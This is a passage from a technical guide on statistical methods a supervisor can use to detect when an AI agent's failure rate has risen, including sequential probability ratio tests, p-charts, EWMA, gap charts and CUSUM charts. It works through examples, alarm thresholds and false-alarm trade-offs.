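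They may also disagree about the factor of 5, because the baseline is an estimate. The interval from the 500-task trial runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. A failure multiplies the odds of degradation by 9 if the true baseline is 1.1%, but by only 2.8 if it is 3.6%. The probability of degradation after three failures in a row could then be anything from 18% to 88%, so the 56% in the table is much less precise than it looks.

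### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) uses the same weights but replaces the starting probability with two risks that the supervisor chooses: α, the risk of declaring a healthy agent degraded, and β, the risk of declaring a degraded agent healthy. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the test works as follows.

1. Calculate the lower limit, ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25, and the upper limit, ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89.
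2. Start a running sum at zero.
3. After each task, add 1.609 for a failure or subtract 0.085 for a success.
4. If the sum reaches the upper limit, stop and conclude that the agent has degraded. If it reaches the lower limit, stop and conclude that the agent is healthy. Otherwise, continue with the next task.

An agent that never fails passes after 27 tasks. If it fails once, it needs 46 successes to pass. The agent is declared degraded if it fails twice in the first five tasks or three times in the first 25.

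When the sum reaches the upper limit, ln A, the likelihood ratio is at least A, which means the outcomes so far are at least A times as probable for a degraded agent as for a healthy one. Degraded agents therefore reach the upper limit at least A times as often as healthy agents do. Degraded agents should reach it with probability 1 − β and healthy ones with probability α, so the supervisor sets A = (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

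These formulas are approximate because the sum moves in jumps and usually goes past the limit. A failure adds 1.609, which is more than half the distance from zero to the upper limit. In the example, this makes the test slightly safer than intended, with actual risks of about 3% and 9.7%. It also lengthens the test a little, to an average of about 42 tasks for a healthy agent and about 35 for a degraded one.

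A test with a fixed number of tasks needs 65 tasks to keep the two risks below 5% and 10%, and it declares the agent degraded if the agent fails at least four. On average, the SPRT saves about a third of those tasks for a healthy agent and nearly half for a degraded one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests whose two risks of error are no higher, the SPRT has the smallest expected number of observations under both hypotheses. Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, credits them with the first proof.

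The theorem covers only the two chosen rates. If the agent's failure rate is 5%, successes and failures balance, and the sum stays between the limits for about 60 tasks on average and sometimes for much longer. The supervisor can't know in advance how long a test will take. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), on sequential evaluation of models, notes that results may also vary between runs because the stopping point depends on the observed performance.

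The test only picks the better supported of two rates, with known risks of picking the wrong one, so passing it doesn't show that the agent's failure rate is 2%. By the rule of three, 27 tasks without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 11%. An SPRT is therefore a poor way to estimate the baseline. For example, if it stops after two failures in a row, the observed failure rate is 100%.

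### AgentAssay: testing an agent after an update

The SPRT suits a question that the supervisor asks once, such as whether an updated agent is still good enough or whether a demoted agent should get its autonomy back. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool that uses the test to check whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. The tool runs the agent repeatedly on set scenarios, and Bhardwaj uses the SPRT to reduce the cost of these runs. If a complex run costs $5 to $15, then checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each costs $25,000 to $75,000.

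AgentAssay uses pass rates instead of failure rates. It tests the hypothesis that the agent passes at least a share θ of its runs against the hypothesis that it passes at most θ − δ, where δ is the smallest drop worth detecting. It calculates Wald's weights and limits at θ and θ − δ. If the true pass rate is between these two values, the supervisor can accept either verdict.

Bhardwaj's example has a required pass rate of 90%, a drop of 10 percentage points, and error risks of 5% and 10%. It gives 109 runs for a fixed-length test and, for an SPRT, an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. The paper's own formulas instead give about 190 runs for the fixed-length test and about 54 for the SPRT in both cases. The 190 is also the wrong comparison, because its formula is for comparing two samples, while the SPRT compares one agent with a fixed standard. A fixed-length test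 against the same standard needs about 100 runs, so the SPRT saves nearly half the runs, much as it does for the 2% and 10% failure rates.

Bhardwaj also measured the savings on agents built on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in online shopping, customer support and code generation. The SPRT stopped after 22 runs on average, 78% fewer than a fixed 100 runs. But every agent passed every run, and a flawless agent reaches the lower limit in the fewest possible runs. The result therefore doesn't show how quickly or reliably the test would catch a real regression. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately damaged agents.

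Repeated runs can also be less informative than they seem. Bhardwaj points out that some model providers store their responses to identical inputs, which artificially reduces the variation between runs. If a provider returns the same stored answer 22 times, the supervisor has only one success.

### Why past successes become a problem

Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, treat a sequential test as the special case of change detection in which the change comes at the first observation. That case fits an agent that has just been updated, because the update made it worse either from the first task or not at all. But an agent in service may perform well for months and then get worse.

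Suppose the supervisor ignores the lower limit and lets the sum run until it reaches the upper one. A healthy agent's sum falls by about 0.051 per task, so after 1,000 tasks it is about −51. If the failure rate then rises to 10%, the sum climbs by about 0.084 per task. It takes about 610 tasks to get back to zero and about 34 more to reach the upper limit, by which time the agent has failed about 64 times since the change. An ordinary significance test of the whole record would detect the change after only about 95 tasks. The SPRT is so slow because its alternative hypothesis is that the agent failed 10% of its tasks from the start, and 20 failures in the first 1,000 tasks are overwhelming evidence against that.

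Charts of surgeons' records can have the same problem. The variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), a popular chart, plots a running total of expected minus observed deaths, which can build up credit without limit. Steiner and Woodall compared it with a CUSUM chart, which doesn't let its sum fall below zero. They simulated surgeons with a normal mortality rate of 10% who lost six patients in a row, from the 94th to the 99th. At the 100th patient, the CUSUM was above its limit in every run, but the VLAD was outside its limits in only 32%.

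The supervisor could limit the credit by starting a new SPRT at zero each time the agent passes. The agent would then have at most about 27 successes of credit when its decline began. A healthy agent would fail one of these tests about every 1,450 tasks on average, since each test has a 3% risk of a false alarm and takes about 42 tasks. CUSUM removes the remaining credit.

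## Running a control chart on the error stream

A monitor that adds up all past successes is slower to raise an alarm, so control charts limit the influence of old results. A p-chart treats each block of tasks separately, and an EWMA chart gives older tasks less weight. A CUSUM chart restarts whenever recent results suggest that the agent is healthy.

To see how the charts differ, suppose the agent fails on tasks 12, 37, 45, 58 and 60 and succeeds on the rest of its first 60 tasks.

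### The p-chart

The p-chart is Shewhart's control chart for proportions. The supervisor divides the error stream into blocks of n tasks and plots the failure rate of each block. The chart raises an alarm when a point lies above the three-sigma limit:

p0 + 3 √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, of a healthy agent's failure rate in one block. For blocks of 50 tasks and a baseline rate of 2%, sigma is about 2 percentage points and the limit is 7.9%. Three failures in a block give a rate of 6% and four give 8%, so it takes four to trigger the alarm.

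The first block of the log contains three failures and raises no alarm. The next point on the chart comes only after task 100. The agent failed four times between tasks 37 and 60, but the boundary at task 50 splits these failures between two blocks.

The three-sigma limit also gives more false alarms than it would if block failure rates were normally distributed. A healthy agent averages one failure per 50 tasks, but an exact binomial calculation shows that one block in 56 has at least four failures, which causes a false alarm every 2,800 tasks on average. Under a normal distribution, only about one block in 740 would exceed the limit. The actual distribution has a long upper tail but can't extend below zero failures, which is just one standard deviation below the mean.

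Emura and Ho (2016) warn in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation* that the chart needs large blocks and a failure rate that is not too small. A common rule of thumb is to make each block large enough to expect at least five failures, which means 250 tasks at a 2% failure rate. If the agent's failure rate rose to 10% at the start of such a block, it would fail about 25 times before the supervisor had a new point to plot.

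The supervisor can instead keep the blocks short and choose the limit from exact binomial probabilities, but the limit must be a whole number of failures, so the options are far apart. Moving the alarm from four failures per 50 tasks to five raises the ARL from 2,800 to 15,600 tasks. It also raises the average delay in detecting a 10% failure rate from 67 to 88 tasks, for a change at the start of a block.

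With the usual three-sigma limit, the block size largely determines how the chart performs. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) reports calculations for a complication that affects 1% of patients. Blocks of 30 patients gave a false alarm every 840 patients and detected a rise to 3% after 150. Blocks of 200 gave a false alarm every 14,400 patients but took 600 to detect the same rise.

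### Run rules

A p-chart with only a three-sigma limit ignores patterns among the points below it. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of 30 points that all lie within the limits, of which the first 25 are above the centre line and the last five below it. Run rules raise an alarm for such patterns. Neuburger and colleagues used two of them:

- two out of three consecutive points lie beyond the two-sigma limit on the same side
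- eight consecutive points lie on the same side of the baseline rate.

In the example, the two-sigma limit is just under 6%, so a block with three failures exceeds it. The first block of the log therefore counts as a warning, and an alarm would follow if either of the next two blocks also had at least three failures.

When the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the two-out-of-three rule shortens the average detection delay from about 360 tasks to 270. It also shortens the ARL by about a quarter, from 2,800 tasks to 2,100. For a rise to 10%, the rule shortens the delay by only two tasks, because a single block usually contains enough failures to raise the alarm. The rule of eight needs at least 400 tasks and is useful only for small, lasting shifts.

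Each added rule brings more false alarms. With normally distributed measurements, the three-sigma rule alone gives a false alarm about every 370 points, and a widely used set of four rules gives one every 92. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter of an online textbook on statistical process control, reports a simulation of 2,000 charts with 24 points each. In half of them, the average shifted by two standard deviations after the 12th point. Two run rules detected the shift in 885 of those 1,000 charts and raised a false alarm in 73 of the 1,000 stable ones. The chapter recommends combining these two rules with the three-sigma rule, but warns that too many rules lead to many needless investigations.

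### The EWMA chart

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart does without blocks. After each task, the supervisor updates an estimate E of the current failure rate:

new E = λx + (1 − λ) × old E.

Here x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and E starts at the baseline rate. The smoothing constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly old outcomes lose influence. With λ = 0.01, the latest outcome has a weight of 1%, and the outcomes 50 and 100 tasks earlier have weights of about 0.6% and 0.4%. With λ = 1, only the latest outcome counts, and the chart becomes a Shewhart chart.

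The alarm limit, once the chart has been running for a few hundred tasks, is

p0 + L √(p0(1 − p0) × λ/(2 − λ)),

where L is the number of standard deviations. For a baseline of 2% and λ = 0.01, the limit is 5.0% with L = 3 and 6.0% with L = 4. In the log, E rises from 2% to 3.9% at task 45, 4.4% at task 58 and 5.3% at task 60. The lower limit would raise an alarm at task 60, and the higher one would not.

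Three standard deviations are usually too few when failures are rare, for the same reason as on the p-chart. At a baseline failure rate of 1%, Neuburger and colleagues used L = 4.3 to get a false alarm about every 15,000 patients. At 10%, L = 3.3 gave one about every 10,000.

A small λ suits small shifts because the chart then averages over many observations. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the detection delays for normally distributed measurements, with every chart set to an ARL of 500 observations. For a shift of half a standard deviation, a Shewhart chart took 201 observations on average and an EWMA with λ = 0.05 took 29. For a shift of four standard deviations, the Shewhart chart was faster, taking 1.2 observations on average while the EWMA took 2.7.

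A rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% is a small shift when measured in standard deviations. A single outcome of a healthy agent has a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so a rise of 0.08 is only 0.57 standard deviations. No chart can reveal a shift this small from one task, so the supervisor has to accumulate evidence over many tasks.

EWMA charts with a small λ react slowly if the agent is already degraded when monitoring begins, for example after a bad update. Lucas and Saccucci suggest a head start, in which E begins partway to the limit. In their example, the process was off target from the beginning, and starting E halfway to the limit triggered the alarm at the third observation instead of the sixth. If the process is healthy, the effect of the head start fades.

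### Charts of the gaps between failures

A third approach counts the successes between consecutive failures. A healthy agent averages 49 successes between failures, and a degraded one averages nine. The g-chart plots each count as a point, so it needs no blocks and gets a new point only when the agent fails.

G-charts are best at showing that a rare failure has become rarer. A p-chart for blocks of 50 tasks can't show that an agent has improved on its 2% failure rate, because the chart's lower control limit is below zero. On a g-chart, improvement appears as an unusually long gap between failures. At a failure rate of 2%, only one gap in 1,000 would contain 342 or more successes, so a gap that long after a prompt fix would be good evidence that the fix worked.

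Detecting deterioration from one gap is much harder. The standard deviation of a healthy agent's gaps is about 49.5, so a lower three-sigma limit would again be below zero. The gaps in the log are 24, 7, 12 and 1. A healthy agent produces a gap of fewer than 25 successes about 40% of the time, so any one of these gaps is weak evidence of deterioration. A healthy agent would produce four such gaps in a row only about 2.5% of the time.

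*The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* (Woodall, 2006) describes a method that uses this idea to watch for a rise in birth defects. The "sets method", which Chen proposed in 1978, raises an alarm when several successive gaps are all shorter than a chosen length.

Gap charts are also less sensitive than CUSUM to a poor estimate of a low baseline event rate, according to research cited by Neuburger and colleagues. When the baseline is known, a CUSUM designed to detect improvement is still faster. In Neuburger and colleagues' own comparison, it took 1,500 patients to detect a fall in the event rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the g-chart took 2,400.

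### CUSUM, step by step

A CUSUM chart for single successes and failures is called a Bernoulli CUSUM. It uses the same weights as the SPRT, +1.609 for a failure and −0.085 for a success. Dividing both by 0.085 gives about +19 and −1, which are easier to use by hand.

1. Start the sum S at zero.
2. After each task, add 19 for a failure or subtract 1 for a success.
3. If the result is below zero, set S to zero.
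4. If S is at least the threshold h, raise an alarm.

In one line, new S = max(0, old S + weight). The log gives these values:

| Tasks | Outcome | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | 11 successes | 0 |
| 12 | Failure | 19 |
| 13–36 | 24 successes | 0 (from task 31) |
| 37 | Failure | 19 |
| 38–44 | 7 successes | 12 |
| 45 | Failure | 31 |
| 46–57 | 12 successes | 19 |
| 58 | Failure | 38 |
| 59 | Success | 37 |
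| 60 | Failure | 56 |

With a threshold of 20, the chart raises an alarm at task 45. With a threshold of 39, it raises one at task 60, after S falls just short at task 58. With a threshold of 58, it has not raised one yet, but it will if the agent fails again by task 78. If the agent keeps succeeding, S returns to zero at task 116.

S always equals the highest total for any stretch of tasks that ends with the latest one, or zero if all those totals are negative. With h = 20, the chart therefore raises an alarm as soon as two failures occur within 20 tasks. With h = 39, it takes three failures within 21 tasks, or four within 41, or five within 61, and so on. Unlike a p-chart, which checks blocks of one length with fixed boundaries, a CUSUM checks stretches of every length after every task.

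Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, writes the chart in another common form. Each failure adds 1 − r and each success subtracts r, where

r = −ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) / ln(p1(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p1))).

For rates of 2% and 10%, r is about 0.05, so a failure adds 0.95 and a success subtracts 0.05. These are the weights +19 and −1 divided by 20, so a threshold of 1 here corresponds to h = 20 with the integer weights.

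Crowder used such a chart on an expensive electronic part for the US nuclear weapons programme, set to raise an alarm after four failures within about 95 parts. On past production records, it raised an alarm around part 1,800, when four out of 61 parts had failed. The problem did not last, and the failure rate over the whole record was only 0.2%, so a supervisor who looked only at that average would have missed it.

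### What the floor at zero does

Step 3 keeps S from falling below zero over a long good record, as a plain running sum would. The first failure after the agent begins to decline therefore always brings S to at least 19.

The floor also makes the chart a series of SPRTs. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, explains that Page's idea was to restart the test each time it concluded that nothing had changed. Page set the lower limit of each test at zero, so a test reaches that conclusion as soon as the evidence no longer points towards degradation.

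In the log, each of the first 11 successes ends a test immediately. The failure at task 12 starts a longer test, which the agent passes at task 31. Each of the next five successes also ends a test immediately. The test that begins at task 37 is still running at task 60 if the threshold is 58.

A chain of SPRTs with the usual lower limit still lets an agent's earlier successes partly offset its later errors. Woodall calls this a disadvantage in medical monitoring, where some analysts had preferred chained SPRTs to CUSUM because their error risks seemed easier to interpret. But those risks apply to a single test, so Woodall recommends judging the whole chain by its run lengths. Other researchers found that the best lower limit is usually much closer to zero than the standard formula suggests.

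An EWMA includes every earlier task, with weights that shrink at a fixed rate as tasks get older. A CUSUM gives equal weight to all tasks since its statistic S last left zero and no weight to earlier ones, so the number of tasks it uses depends on the data.

### Estimating when the change happened

After an alarm, knowing when the error rate shifted helps the supervisor find out what changed. Page proposed looking back to the last time the sum was zero. In the log, that is task 36, so the estimated change point is task 37. The supervisor would first check for updates to the model, prompt or tools shortly before that task. Thresholds of 20 and 39 give the same estimate, although their alarms come 15 tasks apart.

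The estimated change point is rough. S can leave zero only when the agent fails, so the estimate always falls on a failed task. A degraded agent averages nine successes per failure, so the real change may have come several tasks earlier. It may also have come later, if an ordinary failure raised S just before the change.

The estimate also depends on the degraded rate the supervisor chose. Emura and Ho simulated a process whose failure rate rose from 10% after the 100th block of 50 items, and monitored it with a CUSUM designed for a rise to 13%. When the rate rose to 13%, the last zero was at block 101 on average. When it rose to 20%, the last zero was three blocks too early, and when it rose to only 11%, it was 48 blocks too late. Wu (2004) showed in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure* that some bias remains even when the change is exactly the size the chart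 was designed for.

The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which estimates the change point and the new failure rate together. It was more accurate than the last zero when the rate rose to 20%, but less accurate when it rose to 13%. On the short log, it puts the change at task 58 instead of task 37, because the agent failed two of the last three tasks and a new failure rate of 67% fits them very well. The log is too short to tell which estimate is right.

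Emura and Ho proposed a weighted average of the two estimates and tried it on records from a jewellery factory that inspected beads in groups of 50. The number of defective beads rose gradually towards the end. All 54 groups stayed within the limits of a standard Shewhart chart, but a CUSUM raised an alarm at group 53. The estimated change point was group 43 using the last zero, group 50 using maximum likelihood, and group 49 using the weighted average. The 95% confidence interval ran from group 41 to group 53, or more than 600 beads. For an agent, a similarly wide interval would mean checking a long stretch of the change log rather than only the entry nearest to the estimate.

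### Which chart is fastest

Neuburger and colleagues compared the charts on success-or-failure outcomes like those in hospital records, such as death within 90 days of an operation. They adjusted the charts to have similar false alarm rates, then calculated how many patients each chart needed to detect a change. The p-chart included the two run rules, the EWMA used λ = 0.01, and the CUSUM was designed for a doubling of the odds.

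| Event rate before and after | Patients per false alarm | p-chart delay | EWMA delay | CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 14,400 | 1,000 | 990 | 750 |
| 1% to 3% | 14,400 | 600 | 350 | 320 |
| 10% to 15% | 9,800 | 400 | 400 | 330 |
| 10% to 20% | 9,800 | 200 | 170 | 70 |
| 50% to 65% | 8,750 | 200 | 250 | 110 |
| 50% to 75% | 8,750 | 100 | 160 | 50 |

CUSUM was the fastest to detect every rise. Neuburger and colleagues recommend it especially for increases of less than 10 percentage points, which include the rise from 2% to 10%. For larger increases, they also consider the p-chart and EWMA good, though slower. The g-chart could not detect any of these increases.

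The table's figure of 70 patients for a CUSUM to detect a rise from 10% to 20% looks too low. With a false alarm every 9,800 patients, the delay should be about 105 patients. The paper lists a threshold of 3.5 for this baseline, in log-likelihood units, which does give a delay of about 70, but with a false alarm roughly every 1,500 patients. At 105, CUSUM would still be the fastest chart, by a smaller margin. The comparison also somewhat understates how well the EWMA can perform at high event rates, where a larger λ would work better.

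The calculations assume that the baseline is known and constant until the change, and that the change comes at the start of monitoring. Simulations with later changes gave similar results. In a real series of bowel cancer operations with a baseline mortality of 3%, the CUSUM raised an alarm in month 9, the EWMA in month 12 and the p-chart in month 13. The p-chart raised its alarm only because mortality had been above the baseline for eight months in a row.

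The p-chart is the easiest to set up. Both it and the EWMA show an estimated failure rate that anyone can read. A CUSUM value of 38 has no such direct meaning, which Neuburger and colleagues regard as the chart's main drawback. A supervisor can plot an EWMA beside the CUSUM to show roughly how often the agent is failing, and use only the CUSUM to raise alarms.

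## Setting the alarm threshold

Once the supervisor has chosen the weights, the only number left to set in a CUSUM chart is the threshold h. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a later warning when the agent's error rate has risen. The table shows this tradeoff for weights of +19 for a failure and −1 for a success, with a baseline error rate of 2% and a degraded rate of 10%.

| Rule | What raises the alarm | Tasks to a false alarm | Detection delay (tasks) | Extra errors before the alarm |
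|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Any failure | 50 | 10 | 0.8 |
| CUSUM, h = 20 | 2 failures within 20 tasks | 207 | 22 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM, h = 39 | 3 within 21, 4 within 41, … | 935 | 36 | 2.9 |
| CUSUM, h = 58 | 4 within 22, 5 within 42, … | about 4,500 | 54 | 4.3 |

Extra errors are failures beyond those a healthy agent would make, and a decline adds eight per 100 tasks. If the agent completes 100 tasks a day, the first-error rule raises a false alarm twice a day, and the chart with h = 58 raises one every 45 days. But the chart detects a real decline 44 tasks later than the first-error rule, after 3.5 more extra errors. Whether fewer false alarms justify this delay depends on how harmful a needless demotion is compared with an error.

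### Where the run lengths come from

To derive the figures for h = 20, let p be the agent's failure rate and q = 1 − p its success rate.

After any failure that has not raised the alarm, S is 19, and it returns to zero only if the next 19 tasks all succeed, which has probability q^19. Otherwise the agent's next failure raises the alarm. The mean number of failures up to the alarm is 1 for the first failure plus 1/(1 − q^19) for those that follow. Failures come 1/p tasks apart on average, so

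mean run length = (1/p) × (1 + 1/(1 − q^19)).

Consider an alarm that triggers when an agent fails twice within 20 tasks. A healthy agent with a 2% error rate has a 0.98^19, or 0.681, chance of getting through the 19 tasks after a failure without failing again. The alarm therefore takes 4.14 failures on average to trigger, and at one failure per 50 tasks, a false alarm comes after about 207 tasks. For a degraded agent with a 10% error rate, that chance is 0.90^19, or 0.135, so the alarm takes 2.16 failures on average, or about 22 tasks.

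With h = 39, the chart has to keep track of two earlier failures instead of one, and the same reasoning leads to

mean run length = (1/p) × (2 + 1/(1 − q^19(1 + 19p))).

On average, a healthy agent then fails 18.7 times before a false alarm, and a degraded agent fails 3.6 times before detection. The figures for h = 58 come from solving the same kind of equations numerically.

A CUSUM is a series of SPRTs that each start at zero, which gives a second way to calculate the ARL of 207. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the ARL as the mean length of one test divided by the probability that the test ends in an alarm. With h = 20 and a healthy agent, a test lasts 1.32 tasks on average, because most tests end on the first task, when the agent succeeds. About one test in 157 ends in an alarm, so the ARL is 157 × 1.32, or about 207 tasks.

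### Why no rule does better

The ARL in the table grows by a factor of four or five from row to row, while the delay grows by only 12 to 18 tasks. Lorden's theory explains this pattern. If the agent is healthy, the likelihood ratio that starts at any given task has a mean of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches e^h is at most e^−h. A CUSUM in effect starts such a test at every task and raises the alarm when any of them reaches e^h. *Beyond boundaries* recounts Lorden's proof that if each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the whole series has an ARL of at least 1/α. A threshold of ln(ARL), in log-likelihood units, is therefore always high enough to achieve that ARL.

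If the agent has degraded, each task adds KL(p1‖p0) to the sum on average, which is 0.084 in the example. The sum should therefore take about

ln(ARL) / KL(p1‖p0)

tasks to reach the threshold. This is also the limit in Lorden's proof, mentioned earlier, that no rule does substantially better when false alarms are very rare.

Fifteen years later, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any ARL. Any rule that uses the same error stream and averages at least 4,500 tasks between false alarms has a worst-case delay of at least 54 tasks, apart from a tiny discrepancy because the exact ratio of the weights is 18.9, not 19. The proof assumes independent outcomes and an agent that fails at exactly the two chosen rates.

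The delays in the table assume the worst case for a CUSUM, which is a change that occurs while S is zero. The typical delay is only a little shorter, because S is zero about 60% of the time while the agent is healthy. If S is 19 when the agent degrades, the alarm comes 10 tasks sooner on average.

The logarithm in Lorden's formula means that each tenfold rise in the ARL costs about ln 10/0.084 = 27 more tasks of delay, or about two extra errors. A supervisor who finds one false alarm per 4,500 tasks too many can have one per 45,000 with a delay of about 81 tasks. (With the error-prone judge described earlier, whose labels carry about a seventh of the evidence, the same step would cost about 200 tasks.)

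Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, found the same pattern for the stored answers that some agents reuse to save reasoning, which can go out of date without notice. They used a CUSUM with weights of +7 and −1 to detect a rise in a stored answer's failure rate from 5% to 25%. The detection delay was 41 uses when false alarms occurred once per 160,000 uses, and 54 uses when they occurred once per 3 million. Making false alarms 19 times rarer therefore added 13 uses to the delay, as ln(19)/KL predicts for those failure rates.

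### Better approximations for the delay

Although Lorden's formula gives the right price for a tenfold rise in the ARL, it is a poor estimate of the delay itself. For an ARL of 4,500 tasks it gives 100 tasks instead of 54. Two other formulas, with h in log-likelihood units, are more accurate when a supervisor uses them together:

ARL ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / KL(p0‖p1)

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / KL(p1‖p0).

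KL(p0‖p1) is the amount by which a healthy agent's sum would fall per task if there were no floor, here 0.051. When the alarm sounds, S is about h, which equals the average drift per task times the number of tasks, plus the total added back by the floor at zero. If S moved smoothly instead of in jumps, that total would be 1 − e^−h for a degraded agent and e^h − 1 for a healthy one. Subtracting it from h and dividing by the drift per task gives the two formulas.

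To use the two formulas, the supervisor picks an ARL, solves the first for h, and puts that h into the second.

| ARL | Actual delay | ln(ARL)/KL | The two formulas together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | 22 | 63 | 20 |
| 935 | 36 | 81 | 35 |
| 4,500 | 54 | 100 | 53 |

Lorden's formula overestimates the detection delay by more than 40 tasks in every row. The gap approaches a constant 47 tasks, so it becomes negligible relative to the delay only at extremely large ARLs. Even at one false alarm per billion tasks, the formula would give a delay of about 246 tasks, while the delay is closer to 200.

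The supervisor shouldn't use the intermediate value of h as the chart's threshold. As in the SPRT, a failure usually carries the sum past the limit, so the real chart behaves as if its threshold were higher. The threshold of 58 is 4.94 in log-likelihood units, for which the formulas give an ARL of 2,600 and a delay of 47. Both are too low, but the errors largely cancel when the supervisor calculates the delay from the ARL. Wang and Xie describe a correction for the overshoot, and Reynolds and Stoumbos, who proposed the Bernoulli CUSUM in 1999, gave a corrected approximation for designing the chart.

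Lorden's threshold of ln(ARL), by contrast, is too high. To guarantee an average of 4,500 tasks between false alarms, it requires h = 8.4, or about 99 on the integer scale, when 58 is enough. With the higher threshold, the supervisor would detect a shift roughly 40 tasks later.

### Small rises in rare errors

If the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, KL(p1‖p0) is 0.0039, less than a twentieth of its value for a rise from 2% to 10%. At one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, the two formulas give a delay of about 670 tasks, compared with 62 for the larger rise. By then the agent will have failed about 13 times, compared with an expected seven for a healthy agent, so the alarm is based on only a few extra failures.

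The estimate agrees with an independent calculation. In Neuburger and colleagues' comparison of hospital charts, the CUSUM took 750 patients to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, and the formulas give 748.

Moustakides' theorem implies that no other rule could bring the worst-case delay much below 670 tasks. If the supervisor accepts a false alarm every 1,000 tasks, the delay falls to about 240 tasks, which is still more than two weeks for an agent that completes 15 a day. Several agents with the same model, prompt and tools could share one chart, which would shorten the wait in days if the same change affected them all. To shorten it otherwise, the supervisor needs a more informative measure than whether each task succeeded.

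Crowder faced this problem with the electronic part for nuclear weapons. At a defect rate of 0.5%, the chart needed at least a 50% chance of running for 8,000 parts without a false alarm. In simulations where the rate rose to 1%, the chart took more than 881 parts to signal the change half of the time, and more than 3,500 parts 5% of the time. Crowder notes that faster detection would have meant more false alarms.

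### How much run lengths vary

Run lengths vary widely around the ARL because a healthy agent's chart keeps returning to zero, and each return erases the effect of earlier outcomes. Every fresh start has the same small chance of ending in a false alarm, so a chart that has gone a year without one is no more likely to raise one soon than a new chart. Such waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky cite a proof that, for independent outcomes, the run lengths of all the most popular charts approach this distribution as the ARL grows.

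The chance of a false alarm within the first n tasks is then about 1 − e^(−n/ARL). With an ARL of 4,500 tasks:

- about 5% of healthy agents raise a false alarm in their first 230 tasks
- about 10% do so in their first 450
- half do so within 3,100
- about 5% run for more than 13,500 tasks without one.

A false alarm in the first week is weak evidence that the threshold is too low. A threshold is also easy to misjudge from one agent's history, because more than a third of healthy agents get past 4,500 tasks without a false alarm.

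Detection delays vary too. Crowder simulated a chart that raised the alarm after two failures within 25 parts. When the defect rate was 6%, half of the alarms came within about 30 parts, but one in 20 took more than about 100. Because the distribution is skewed, Crowder designs charts by the median run length. For false alarms, the median is about 69% of the mean, so a supervisor who reads "8,000" in a chart's specification needs to know which of the two it is.

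The ARL can also mislead for a more basic reason: it is an average, so it can hide a high chance of early false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first task for half of all healthy agents and at task 8,999 for the other half has an ARL of 4,500 tasks, yet nobody would want to use it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) therefore also requires the chance of a false alarm within the first n tasks to be at most n/ARL, for every n. With an ARL of 4,500 tasks, the chance of a false alarm in the first 450 tasks can be at most 10%. In one of the paper's examples, a rule meets the ARL requirement almost exactly and appears to detect a change within two observations, but no rule that meets the stronger requirement can detect that change quickly.

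Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe a similar safeguard, a limit on the chance of a false alarm in any window of a given length, provided that none has occurred before it. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (2018) also concerns thresholds that satisfy stronger criteria than the ARL, because the ARL does not generally control false alarms at each moment. The distinction matters little for a CUSUM on independent outcomes, where the exponential distribution links all these measures, but it matters more when outcomes are dependent.

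### Three ways to find h

The supervisor can calculate the ARL for any threshold exactly, because the next value of S depends only on its present value and the next outcome. A process with this property is a Markov chain. Let L(s) be the mean number of tasks until the alarm when S is now s. One more task always passes, after which S has either risen by 19 or fallen by 1, so

L(s) = 1 + p × L(s + 19) + q × L(s − 1).

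L(s + 19) is zero if s + 19 is at or above the threshold, and L(−1) equals L(0) because of the floor. With h = 58 there are 58 equations, one for each value of s from 0 to 57, and a spreadsheet can solve them. L(0) is the ARL when p is 2% and the detection delay when p is 10%. The supervisor tries different thresholds until L(0) is acceptable at both rates.

If the weights are not whole numbers, software can divide the range from zero to h into many small steps and round S to the nearest one. Gomon's *bernoulli_ARL* (2025), a function for the statistical language R, does this with 200 steps in its example.

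Published tables save this effort. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* recommends designs for 18 baseline rates from 0.1% to 4%, with five sizes of increase for each, and explains how to interpolate between them. A geometric CUSUM updates once per failure, using the number of successes since the last one, and Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that it is equivalent to a Bernoulli CUSUM. The supervisor should check whether a table counts run lengths in tasks or in failures, because the two differ by a factor of 50 at a 2% failure rate.

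Simulation is the slowest method but the most flexible. The supervisor simulates many healthy agents, runs the chart on each until it raises an alarm, and averages the run lengths. Because the run lengths' standard deviation is about as large as their mean, 1,000 runs give the ARL to within about 6%, and 10,000 runs to within about 2%. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) compared simulation with the Markov chain method for a chart used in disease surveillance. The results were close, but 1,000 simulations took about 300 times as long as the Markov chain method, which the paper recommends for practical use.

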